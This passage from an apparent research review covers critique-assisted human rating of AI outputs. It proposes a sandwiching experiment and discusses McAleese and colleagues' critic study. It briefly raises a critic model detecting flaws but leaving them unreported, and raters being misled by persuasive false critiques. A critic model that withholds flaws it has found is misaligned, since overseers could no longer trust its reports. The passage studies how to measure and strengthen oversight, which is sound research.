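| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | Exam questions | No | Standard exam answers | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political and charity appeals | Yes | An automated fact-checker, for claims only | No |

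The studies with the most dependable labels mostly used questions with a fixed set of answers, while the open-ended answers outside code had no independent labels. A sandwiching experiment with critiques could provide dependable labels for open-ended answers. Specialists would first list the flaws in a set of long reports, taking as long as they needed. Raters without their expertise would then judge the reports, some with critiques and some without, and the specialists would score those judgments.

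To find out where critique assistance fails, researchers could record both the critic's estimate of whether each section was flawed and the critiques it wrote. Comparing the estimates with the specialists' lists of flaws would measure detection, and comparing them with the critiques would show which detected flaws went unreported. Researchers could also add persuasive critiques that the specialists knew to be false, to measure how well raters could reject them. The experiment could use several groups of raters, from near-experts to people who knew nothing about the subject. If the benefit of critiques persisted as raters' knowledge decreased, it would be more reasonable to expect it to persist when even specialists could not judge the answer.

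Developers want better ratings because they expect them to produce better models, another assumption that tests of raters cannot check. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would train one model on ratings made with critiques and another on ratings made without them, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledge that it might not, because a critic that removes some of the raters' biases can also introduce new ones, and training will reinforce these if they are consistent.
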